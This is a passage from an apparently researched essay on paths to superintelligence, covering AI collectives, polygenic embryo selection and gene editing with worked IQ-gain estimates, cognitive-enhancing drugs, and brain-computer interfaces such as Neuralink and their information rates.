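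Genewein and colleagues write that human intelligence already combines into superintelligent organisations, and they cite Danzig's (2022) argument that bureaucracies and markets are a kind of artificial intelligence. The claim is somewhat persuasive, because a pharmaceutical company can develop a drug that no employee could develop alone, and a market price reflects information scattered among millions of buyers and sellers.

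These groups are also slow and lose much of what their members know. A scientist may need months to write up a result and a colleague hours to read it, and the write-up leaves out much of what the scientist learned. Groups are weakest on problems that cannot be divided. Einstein relied on other people for food and education, but ten thousand clerks could not have divided the reasoning that led to general relativity among themselves. The claim also fails under DeepMind's definition, which requires an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts.

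AI collectives would be much faster than human ones and could exchange far more information. Kim and colleagues found that agents, much like people, have to compress what they know into messages, so some information would still be lost. Problems that cannot be divided would be as hard to share among AI systems as among people.

Groups can also be less sensible than their members. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) argues that people who expect socialising AI agents to become superintelligent overlook collective stupidity. Copies of one model are especially prone to this. If five agents each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 94 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong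 answers look more certain.

### One AGI or many systems

A centrally directed collective of AI systems fits the familiar picture of a single AGI that overtakes humanity fairly well, because its members serve one plan even though they may be separate programs. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use the term "group agent" for an organised group whose beliefs and goals can differ from its members'. Genewein and colleagues think a fully automated corporation could become a group agent, and for most purposes outsiders could treat it as a single superintelligence.

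The picture fits markets and services poorly. An agent economy might solve problems beyond any human institution even though its members worked for rival owners and none of them had overtaken anyone. Drexler's services would share no goal beyond the tasks people gave them. Fletcher and Khan therefore think it is more useful to ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence at scale than to ask which model is smartest.

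A collective might also surpass human groups without any new model, simply because its operator bought more computers or organised the agents better. Measures such as METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index track individual models, so they could miss the change.

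## Raising human intelligence through genes and drugs

Some companies already sell embryo selection, in which parents choose between embryos partly by predicted intelligence, but its gains are small. Repeated selection and gene editing might achieve much more, though nobody can yet do either safely in people. Existing drugs do little to raise intelligence in healthy adults.

### From fertilisation to choice

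Embryo selection takes place during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A woman takes hormones so that several eggs mature at once, and doctors collect the eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. After about five days, an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory reads their DNA. Software then gives each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The clinic transfers the embryo with the best score to the womb and keeps the others frozen. If the pregnancy fails, the clinic tries the embryo with the next best score.

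Researchers calculate the weights in a score by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. They do not need to know what any variant does. Many variants are only markers that people tend to inherit together with the ones that affect the brain, but markers are good enough for ranking embryos.

IVF clinics have always had to decide which embryo to transfer first, and according to *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*, an embryologist usually ranks them by how they look under a microscope. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review, reports that patients in some countries can already have embryos screened for their risk of conditions such as diabetes and schizophrenia. Selecting for intelligence involves the same procedure, but with a genetic score for intelligence instead of disease risk.

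### The expected gain

On average, the chosen embryo exceeds a randomly chosen one by:

expected gain = E(n) × s × √q

E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of embryos. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of genetic potential among embryos of the same parents, and q is the share of genetic variance that the score captures. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used a spread of 7.5 IQ points, on a scale where the population's standard deviation is 15, and assumed a perfect score (q = 1). The table adds to their figures a row for five embryos and the gains if the score captures only a fifth of the genetic variance.

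| Embryos | E(n) | Gain with a perfect score (IQ points) | Gain if the score captures a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 10.9 |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain in intelligence, because exceptional embryos become rarer the further they are above average. Better scores also bring diminishing returns, because the gain is proportional to the square root of the variance a score captures. A score has to capture four times as much variance to double the gain.

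"A fifth of the variance" can mean a fifth of the genetic variance or a fifth of the total variance in IQ. A spread of 7.5 points implies that genes account for half of the total, so a score that captures a fifth of the genetic variance captures a tenth of the total. Choosing the best of ten embryos with that score would add about 5 points, while a score that captured a fifth of the total would add about 7. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, measured accuracy against the total variance. They simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults, using a score that captured 4.3 per cent of the total, and found a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

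One round of IVF typically yields five viable embryos, some of which are then lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos using the best genetic score then available. When it modelled the losses in two groups of real IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

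The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues consider a couple of average intelligence who choose among ten embryos using a polygenic score that captures 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 per cent range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below average. The same researchers studied 28 large families with grown-up children and found that in most of them, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was not the tallest.

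### What companies claim and how geneticists answer

According to UC Davis, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that parents, many of them from the technology elite, were paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests sold partly as a way to screen embryos for IQ. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates the gain from Heliospect's screening service at about 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mainly on the number of embryos.

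A genetic score can look more accurate than it is for choosing between embryos. Parents who carry variants associated with education may also provide more books, money and help with homework. Their children inherit the variants and do well at school, so the variants predict success even if they have no effect on the child's brain. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction cannot help parents choose between them. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore argues that companies need to check their scores on siblings.

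The developers of one commercial score did this with 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British research database. The score correlated with results on a short reasoning test at 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 within families. The test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. After correcting for this, the developers estimated a within-family correlation of 0.46 with underlying ability.

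Geneticists who doubt such services argue that genetic scores can predict little of the difference in IQ between siblings. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a study of siblings in which common variants explained 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families. That would be the most that any score built from common variants in the usual way could explain. The next table converts these figures into IQ gains, assuming that the variance among siblings is half that in the population.

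| Score | Share of variation captured | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public score cited in the critique | 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Commercial score, as tested | 12.6% | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Ceiling for common variants | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Commercial score, corrected for test error | 20.8% | 5.6 points | 7.4 points |

The corrected commercial figure is above the ceiling, but the two are on different scales. The ceiling applies to results on real, imperfect tests, and the uncorrected commercial figure is just below it. If the tests behind the ceiling were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the same correction would raise it to about 23 per cent. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether to correct for measurement error. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than luck on one test, but it makes the result sound more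 impressive than anything the researchers observed directly. According to the critique, when the same person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average, more than any gain in the table.

The developers have also kept their method secret, so nobody outside the company can verify the score's accuracy. According to Live Science (2026), scientists have not agreed on a standard for when a score is accurate enough to use, and companies have little obligation to disclose which studies their services rely on. The review *Foretelling the Future* describes polygenic screening as still experimental, with most of the data coming from models rather than births.

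A finding from UK Biobank suggests that researchers do not fully understand what the scores measure. Variants associated with higher intelligence when children carried them tended to be associated with lower intelligence when only the parents carried them, and the correlation between the two associations was −0.59. Biased sampling could explain part of this, but simulations with strong bias reproduced less than half of it.

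Polygenic scores could still improve. Recent analyses that include rare variants suggest that DNA differences could explain 33 to 40 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. If a score captured all 40 per cent within families, the best of ten embryos would gain about 10 IQ points. A single round of selection cannot do much better without more embryos.

### Many rounds of selection

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the process without waiting for children to grow up. In Shulman and Bostrom's version, a laboratory selects the best embryos from a large set. It extracts stem cells from them and turns these into eggs and sperm, a step they suggest might take six months or less. It then combines the eggs and sperm to produce new embryos and selects again, and only the last round produces a baby.

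Choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect genetic score would add 11.5 points, so ten rounds at that rate would add 115 points in about five years. A score that captured a fifth of the genetic variance would add 52. Real gains would shrink as selection used up the differences between embryos. The score would also become less accurate, because each round of reproduction shuffles the DNA and separates some markers from the variants that affect intelligence. If each round added 10 per cent less than the one before, the totals would be about 75 and 34 points.

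The main technical obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have bred mice this way, but no laboratory has reported a human birth. The process would have to work reliably many times in a row, and lab-grown cells can pick up new mutations or lose the chemical marks that control which genes are active. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guessed that the method was more than ten years away and would cost $1 million to $100 million.

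Enhanced children might not be very closely related to the people who raised them. Shulman and Bostrom, whom *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes, explain that repeated crossing within one family would cause inbreeding, so a laboratory would need many donors or would have to use much of its selection to remove harmful variants. They suggest spreading the fixed cost over many enhanced children, who would then be more closely related to one another than to their parents.

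Laboratory-grown eggs would be useful even for a single round of embryo selection, because a couple could have hundreds of embryos to choose from. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that this might add one to two standard deviations to a trait, or 15 to 30 points of IQ. The upper end looks too high for intelligence alone. If the embryos' genetic potential for IQ varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, choosing the best of 500 would add only about 23 points even with a perfect genetic predictor, and about 10 with one that captured a fifth of the genetic variance.

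### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among variants that the parents already have, while editing could introduce others. Tools such as CRISPR find a particular DNA sequence and cut or rewrite it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

Intelligence would require far more edits because each variant does so little. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect it equally, that each has a better and a worse version, and that both versions are equally common. Everyone carries two copies of each variant, or 20,000 in all. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, the effect of one copy, a, satisfies:

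20,000 × ¼ × a² = 112.5

This gives an effect of 0.15 points per edit, so 100 successful edits would add 15 points. Real variants differ in their effects, and editors could start with those that have the largest, so the first 100 edits might add more.

To raise intelligence by editing embryos, scientists would first have to know which genetic variants to change. A variant that is only correlated with intelligence is good enough for selecting embryos, but editing it does nothing if a neighbouring variant is the real cause. If only one edit in five changed a causal variant, 100 edits would add 3 IQ points. Each edit might also damage DNA elsewhere. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, the overall risk would be about 10 per cent for 100 edits and 63 per cent for 1,000. An edit can also take effect in only some of an embryo's cells, and testing a few cells may not reveal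 this.

*SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on human routes, describes a form of the idea called "spell-checking", which would remove the rare harmful mutations that everyone carries. It would avoid creating combinations of unusual variants, though researchers would still have to identify which mutations are harmful. A laboratory might instead build a genome from scratch, choosing the best version of every variant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that this would cost about $1 billion and was decades away.

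### Editing adult brains

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. A treatment would have to get a gene editor past the blood-brain barrier, reach a large share of the brain's neurons, and make many changes in each without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. Nobody has done anything close to this. In 2025 American doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed to correct a single mutation in his liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain.

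Even perfect delivery might achieve little in adults, because some variants probably affect intelligence by guiding how the brain grows before birth and in childhood. Researchers don't know how much of the total effect comes from these variants.

### Drugs and nutrition

Stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and the wakefulness drug modafinil have small effects on healthy adults. In pooled trials, the average improvement on cognitive tests was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 2 or 3 points on an IQ scale. Amphetamine showed little or no overall benefit in such trials. These drugs mostly help people stay alert and pay attention, and the effects wear off within hours. Evidence for supplements is weaker. *SRG 4* reports that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not be surprised if creatine gave ordinary people an extra 3 IQ points, but this is a guess.

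Correcting a deficiency can do more. Participants in the same discussion put the average gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 points, and one estimated that falling lead exposure added perhaps 5 points among American teenagers between the late 1970s and early 1990s. These gains matter a great deal to public health, but each is available only once, since someone with enough iodine gets no benefit from more.

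One possible reason drugs do so little to raise intelligence is that evolution would probably have already made any simple chemical change that greatly improved the brain without drawbacks. This argument has gaps, because evolution worked under conditions that no longer hold. A change that made the brain use more energy might have been fatal during a famine but harmless today.

### Side effects, safety and law

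Most variants affect more than one trait, so choosing for intelligence could raise the risk of a disorder. Autism and anorexia are common worries because earlier studies found genetic links between them and cognitive traits. The developers of the commercial score checked it against 20 psychological traits in more than 5,000 American children. Children with higher scores tended to have fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and the developers found no increase in autistic traits. These results are reassuring about small changes, but they provide little evidence about iterated selection or heavy editing, which would produce combinations of variants that no living person has.

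Parents can reduce the risk by selecting on several traits at once, for example by combining scores for intelligence and major diseases, but this makes the gain in intelligence smaller.

The law differs greatly between methods and countries. No US federal law prevents parents from selecting embryos for intelligence, while Britain allows embryo testing only for serious medical conditions. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in many countries, and since 2015 the US Congress has used spending laws to stop regulators from considering applications to do so. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

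### Ethical objections

Governments in the early twentieth century forcibly sterilised people they considered unfit, and critics see embryo selection as a return to eugenics. Defenders answer that parents would now choose freely. Some, such as the philosopher Julian Savulescu, go further and argue that parents have a moral obligation to select the best children they can. Robert Sparrow objects in *A not so new eugenics* that if producing better children is so important, it is hard to explain why the state should leave the decision to parents. His argument is effective against those who claim a duty to enhance, but much less so against those who think only that parents should be allowed to.

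Unequal access is a more practical problem. At $50,000, enhancement would mostly benefit the children of the rich. Prices may fall, and governments could pay for the service as they pay for schools. Even then, the scores would not work equally well for everyone, because researchers built most of them from the DNA of people with European ancestry. The commercial score's effect was only about two-thirds as large among African American children as among European American children. Larger studies of other populations could narrow the gap.

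Others worry about harm to the child. It is hard to say that embryo selection wrongs the chosen child, because choosing another embryo would have produced a different person. Editing, however, alters a particular embryo, and a mistake would harm the person it becomes. With either method, parents who paid for a clever child may be disappointed, and the child may suffer for it.

Public opposition could also hold the technology back. In a 2004 American survey, cited in slides from the National Academies, 68 per cent approved of selecting embryos to avoid a fatal childhood disease, but only 28 per cent approved of doing so for strength or intelligence. *Iterated embryo selection* points out that attitudes to IVF changed quickly after the first birth in 1978. The share of Americans who said they would use it if infertile rose from 18 per cent in 1969 to 53 per cent in 1978. The precedent is imperfect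 because IVF treated a medical problem.

### Could enhanced people be superintelligent?

One round of embryo selection could not produce a superintelligent person. Even with 1,000 embryos and a perfect polygenic score, a couple whose children would otherwise average an IQ of 100 could expect a child with an IQ of 124, which about one person in 18 already exceeds. A couple whose children would average 145 could expect 169, a level that fewer than one person in 400,000 reaches but that some people already have. Cloning needs no polygenic score, but a clone's genetic potential cannot exceed the donor's.

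Small gains could still produce many more people with very high IQs. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the number of people above 145 would nearly triple. If only the one child in ten who came from a selected embryo gained those points, the number would rise by less than a fifth. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that even 10 per cent of Americans would ever use the technology, because IVF is so demanding.

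Going well beyond the human range would require iterated selection, extensive editing or a synthetic genome. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Animal breeding offers some support. Broiler chickens bred in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 strain, far outside the original range. But fast-growing chickens also suffer from leg and heart problems, so pushing one trait that far may have harmful side effects.

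In the example with 10,000 variants, an average person carries 10,000 worse copies, and by this arithmetic replacing them all would add 1,500 IQ points. The arithmetic becomes unreliable long before that point. IQ measures how a person ranks among others, and a score of 190 already corresponds to about one person in a billion, so there is nobody to calibrate a test on for a score of 250. The calculation also depends on effects adding up in the same way outside the range that researchers have studied, and it leaves out physical limits such as the brain's energy supply and the size of a baby's head at birth.

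Even if a gain of 100 IQ points were possible and meaningful, the person might make discoveries that nobody else could, but would still read and communicate at roughly human speed. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion argued that even someone far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. Such a person would therefore fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though a large group of such people might meet it.

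### The length of a human generation

In the same discussion, another participant rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with people in place of machines. Pearce expects something similar in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He imagines people using narrow AI to debug their own genes, first single genes and then hundreds, with each improvement helping them make the next.

The argument applies about as well to people as to machines, but the process would be much slower. An embryo selected in late 2026 would not become a 25-year-old researcher until 2052. Iterated selection shortens the time between rounds, but not the time a child takes to grow up. If the technique worked today, ten rounds would take five years, and the resulting child would turn 25 in about 2057. Three such cycles, each designed by the people the previous one produced, would take more than 90 years. This delay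 is also a problem for proposals to enhance people before anyone builds superintelligent AI.

Testing is slow for the same reason. Researchers can check a polygenic score on living adults, but they cannot know how a new combination of variants affects adult intelligence until someone who has it grows up. Tests at the age of nine or ten would give an early indication, though genes account for less of the variation in intelligence at that age than in adulthood.

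Ordinary scientists could improve the techniques in the meantime, perhaps with help from AI, so progress could be faster than one step per generation. But enhanced people would not be driving that progress, so it would not be the feedback loop that Good's argument requires. Adult gene editing could produce that loop much faster, because researchers could use each improvement on themselves, but it is one of the least developed methods.

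## Joining people to AI through brain implants and teamwork

Human-machine merger would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, because adults could use each improvement as soon as engineers made it. The machine's share of the work would also improve as fast as AI does. Brain implants have so far restored abilities that paralysed people had lost, but nobody has shown that an implant can raise a healthy person's intelligence. Working with AI through a screen makes many people better at their jobs, although in some fields the AI now does at least as well on its own.

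### The case for merger

Ray Kurzweil wants machinery to become part of the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he proposed sending microscopic robots through the brain's blood vessels to exchange signals with neurons. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that people would connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which he says made language and science possible. He expects the machine part to keep getting more powerful while the biological part stays the same, so that machines eventually do most of a person's thinking.

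Zheng and Meister quote Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, as saying that people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that a faster interface would let them live in symbiosis with AI. According to Erler and Müller, he thinks AI will make people obsolete unless they augment themselves radically, but it is much less clear how the augmentation would work.

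Sam Altman argued in *The Merge* (2017), an essay he wrote while helping to run OpenAI, that humans and machines had already begun to merge. He wrote that people took direction from their phones about what to do and when, that search engines shaped what they thought, and that people in turn kept improving the algorithms. He thought a merger could involve electrodes in the brain, or that everyone might just become very close friends with a chatbot. He called merging "probably our best-case scenario", mainly because he expected people and a separate, superior species to come into conflict.

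Musk's proposal needs a faster connection between brain and computer. Kurzweil's needs artificial tissue, or something like it, that takes part in thinking. Altman's loosest version needs no new device, so it could succeed even if every implant failed.

### How an implant turns nerve signals into commands

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Ashlee Vance's magazine profile *The Merge* describes the first operation, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016.

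When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire, even though the signal never reaches the muscles. The electrodes pick up these impulses, and software counts them over intervals of a few hundredths of a second. A program called a decoder then converts the counts into a command. A simple decoder for moving a cursor is:

v = W · x

Here x is the list of impulse counts, one for each electrode, v is the velocity of the cursor and W is a table of weights. To find the weights, the system shows the person a series of targets, and the person imagines moving towards each one. Since the positions of the targets are known, the software can choose the weights that best reproduce the intended movements. Most current decoders use neural networks instead of a single table, but they are trained on examples in the same way.

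Typing works similarly. In a trial by BrainGate, an American academic research group, participants tried to move their fingers as if typing on a keyboard. An AI model predicted the intended letters from these attempts, as Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* explains. A language model then corrected the text. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that calibrating the system took as few as 30 attempted sentences.

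An implant's signals drift over time, partly because the electrodes shift, so decoders need recalibrating. Neuralink's participants spent an average of 55 minutes a week on this, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company then trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable as the signals change. Without any change to the electrodes, the model has cut recalibration to about 10 minutes a week for some participants, and in one experiment it kept a decoder working about 20 months after calibration.

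### What writing to the brain would need

Electrodes can also send current into the brain and make nearby neurons fire. This works best where the brain normally receives a signal. Cochlear implants convert sound into pulses on about 20 electrodes in the inner ear, and most users learn to understand speech from this crude input. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* cites an experiment in which sending artificial touch signals directly to a person's brain improved their control of a robotic arm.

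Restoring vision has been harder. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work, everyone with a retinal implant remained legally blind. A trial of a newer implant, PRIMA, had better results in 2025. Most participants who completed a year could read letters again, though only slowly and in a small central area of their vision.

Sending knowledge to the brain would be much harder than sending sensations. People probably store what they know in the strengths of about 10^14 synapses, and the N1 has one electrode for roughly every 100 billion synapses. Making neurons fire changes those strengths only indirectly. Engineers would also have to know how a particular person's brain represents, say, the rules of contract law.

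The closest experiment to date aimed only to improve recall. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, while people with epilepsy memorised pictures. They then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns derived from each person's own successful attempts, and recall improved by about a third. The stimulation did not give people memories of anything they hadn't seen.

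Copying skills raises a further problem because skills involve the body. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity to someone else. The pattern would also have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. The paper leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts could ever be written directly into the brain.

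### Trial results to late 2026

Neuralink had 21 recipients worldwide in late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own publications. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) reports a 26th by June, based on a social media post. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device. Some of the implant's threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain after surgery, and the company changed its methods for later recipients. No regulator has approved the implant for general use.

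Cursor control is the company's best result. Researchers usually score it with a grid of targets:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares in the grid. One participant reached 11.32 bits per second in 2026, up from Neuralink's previous record of 10.39. The company puts the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. On a grid of 900 squares, 11.32 bits per second would be about 69 correct selections a minute. As Chip.pl points out, laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, and this result comes from the company's own technical report.

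Communication in words is easier to compare. Card and colleagues, in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), used 256 electrodes to decode the attempted speech of a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, Willett and colleagues at Stanford and Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco had decoded speech faster, but with many more errors. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) gives Neuralink's figure for one participant in its speech trial. The last column of the table uses Zheng and Meister's rule that English carries about one bit per character, with five characters to a word.

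| System | Words per minute | Errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing, better of two participants | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Card and colleagues, speech | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Neuralink, typing with ten imagined fingers | up to 40 | not given | 3.3 |
| Willett and colleagues, speech | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech, one participant's first week | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Metzger and colleagues, speech | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
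| Expert typist | 120 | | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | | 13 |

The bit rates are not adjusted for errors, so they make the least accurate systems look better than they are. The Neuralink speech figure would be the best combination of speed and accuracy in the table, but it covers one person for one week and nobody has verified it independently.

Altman has since co-founded an implant company, Merge Labs. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reports that it was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched. OpenAI led a funding round of about $250 million in January 2026, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026). Merge Labs plans to combine ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain, with molecules that interact with neurons, rather than put electrodes into brain tissue. Existing ultrasound methods detect changes in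 blood flow, which lag behind nerve impulses by a second or more. The molecules would have to provide a much faster signal to compete with electrodes on speed.

### Restored function and ability above normal

Erler and Müller define enhancement as improving someone's functioning beyond the normal range or giving them a capacity that people do not normally have. They also recognise "therapeutic enhancements", which restore a lost function by unusual means. An implant that lets a paralysed person use a computer belongs in this group because it restores an ordinary ability by letting them control the device by thought, which people cannot normally do.

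Patients benefit greatly. Before his implant, Arbaugh tapped a screen with a stick in his mouth. He has since gone back to studying. Tesla Mag reports that another recipient, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. But for most purposes a healthy person would gain nothing. The fastest speech implant in the table is about half as fast as comfortable narration, and anyone who can talk can already dictate to a computer without surgery.

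The cursor record is the only result in these trials above the normal range. It exceeds the top of Neuralink's average range for mouse users by 13 per cent, but only on the narrow task of selecting highlighted squares quickly, which does not measure intelligence. Implants also carry risks of infection, bleeding and brain damage, which a paralysed person may reasonably accept but a healthy one may not. Upgrading the electrodes requires another operation, while the connected AI may improve every few months.

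### Ten bits per second

The strongest argument against Musk's plan is Zheng and Meister's estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second. They calculate it from the number of actions a person could have chosen and how quickly the person chooses. An expert typist produces ten characters a second, each carrying one bit. Estimates for other tasks range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, depending partly on how researchers count.

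These tasks all use slow muscles, which a defender of implants might blame for the low rates. Zheng and Meister therefore also consider competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, which comes to about 12 bits a second. That is no faster than typing, although studying the cube requires hardly any movement. They conclude that a telephone would serve Musk as well as an implant.

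People could also convey far more information with their bodies than they do. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle estimates that describing the movements of 14 major joints takes about 465 bits a second, assuming each joint has ten possible positions and is updated ten times a second. If slow fingers were limiting how fast people express their thoughts, they could in principle learn to signal with more of the body.

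Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, accepts the low figure but not the conclusion that implants need little capacity. A speed camera has to photograph a whole car in detail to recover the few characters on its number plate, and an implant may similarly have to record millions of bits to identify one decision reliably. He adds that people want to see and move for themselves, and that someone who has lost their sight would not accept a spoken description of their children's faces as a replacement.

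These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they do not show that an implant would speed up thought. Paradromics reports that its device achieved more than 200 bits a second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, while recording from the brains of sheep as they listened to tones. That rate measures how much information about a sound the implant could extract, not how much an animal or a person could choose to express.

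Zheng and Meister's estimate could still be too low for thoughts that people never express. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* notes that the evidence comes from people using their natural bodies, so the speed of any hidden stream of thought remains an open question. The trials show implants approaching 10 bits a second, but they do not settle the question because most of these devices read signals for moving the hands or mouth, which would be slow even if other thoughts were fast.

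### What a hundredfold faster link would speed up

Suppose someone spends an hour working on a problem with an AI. They type for 6 minutes, read its answers for 24, and spend 20 deciding what to ask and whether the answers are right. The AI works for the other 10 minutes. The table shows the effect of making the connection a hundred times faster, first only from the person to the AI and then in both directions.

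| Activity | Now | Faster from person to AI | Faster both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 6 min | 0.06 min | 0.06 min |
| Reading | 24 min | 24 min | 0.24 min |
| Deciding and judging | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Waiting for the AI | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Total | 60 min | 54.1 min | 30.3 min |
| Speed-up | | 1.1 times | 2 times |

The second column favors the implant because it assumes that the person has already worked out what to say. Composing a 300-word instruction at 10 bits a second takes two and a half minutes, even if the link can then send it in a second and a half. The third column favors the implant even more, because reading is slow due to the time people need to understand the words, and the eye already sends the brain far more information than they can use.

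The same link would greatly help a paralysed person. Someone using the BrainGate system needs almost 14 minutes to type 300 words, and a link that let them write as fast as an expert typist would save more than 11 of those minutes. Once the link keeps up with how fast the person can decide what to say, making it faster saves almost no time. To go further, an implant would have to speed up thinking itself, including deciding, judging and understanding.

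### Bostrom's objection and the replies to it

Nick Bostrom made a similar objection in his 2014 book, arguing that faster input would do little for thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at making sense of it. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from them. He was equally doubtful about sending thoughts between brains, because each brain represents ideas in its own way, without the shared code that lets speakers understand each other's words.

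One reply is that the brain could learn to use an implant, as it does with a cochlear implant. Neuralink's participants begin by imagining hand movements, but after a few minutes many just think of where the cursor should go. Experiments on monkeys suggest such learning has limits. Sadtler and colleagues (2014) found that monkeys could quickly learn to control a cursor with activity patterns their brains already produced, but had much more trouble with unfamiliar ones. Later work showed that they could learn some new patterns over several days. Learning to think with a million artificial neurons would also be much harder than learning to steer a cursor.

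AI could do the interpreting instead. Language models already correct the output of speech implants, and a system trained on many people's brains might need very little calibration for a new user. But the better a system gets at guessing what someone means, the more it may choose for them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that a word can be active in the brain when it is only one of several candidates, or when the person is deliberately suppressing it. The person therefore has to confirm what they meant, and they can do that only as fast as people make decisions.

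Kurzweil's version offers a better reply. Artificial cortex that took part in forming thoughts could improve them without speeding up their output. A brilliant physicist speaks no faster than anyone else, and a superintelligence that could communicate only 10 bits a second might still say extraordinary things. The low human bit rate therefore does not limit how intelligent a brain with added parts could be, though it does limit how fast people can direct a machine.

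Such a brain would need a far denser connection than any yet built. The two halves of the brain communicate through roughly 200 million nerve fibres, almost 200,000 times the number of electrodes in the N1, and the signals travel both ways. Engineers would also have to build artificial cortex that could do useful work with those signals, and nobody knows how natural cortex does this. Copying a whole brain into software would avoid the need for this connection but would require even more of that knowledge.

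### Merger without surgery

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, proposed a partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of this instantly, he could have worked almost seven times as fast. He conceded that machines might eventually think better alone, and guessed that the partnership before then could last 10 years or 500.

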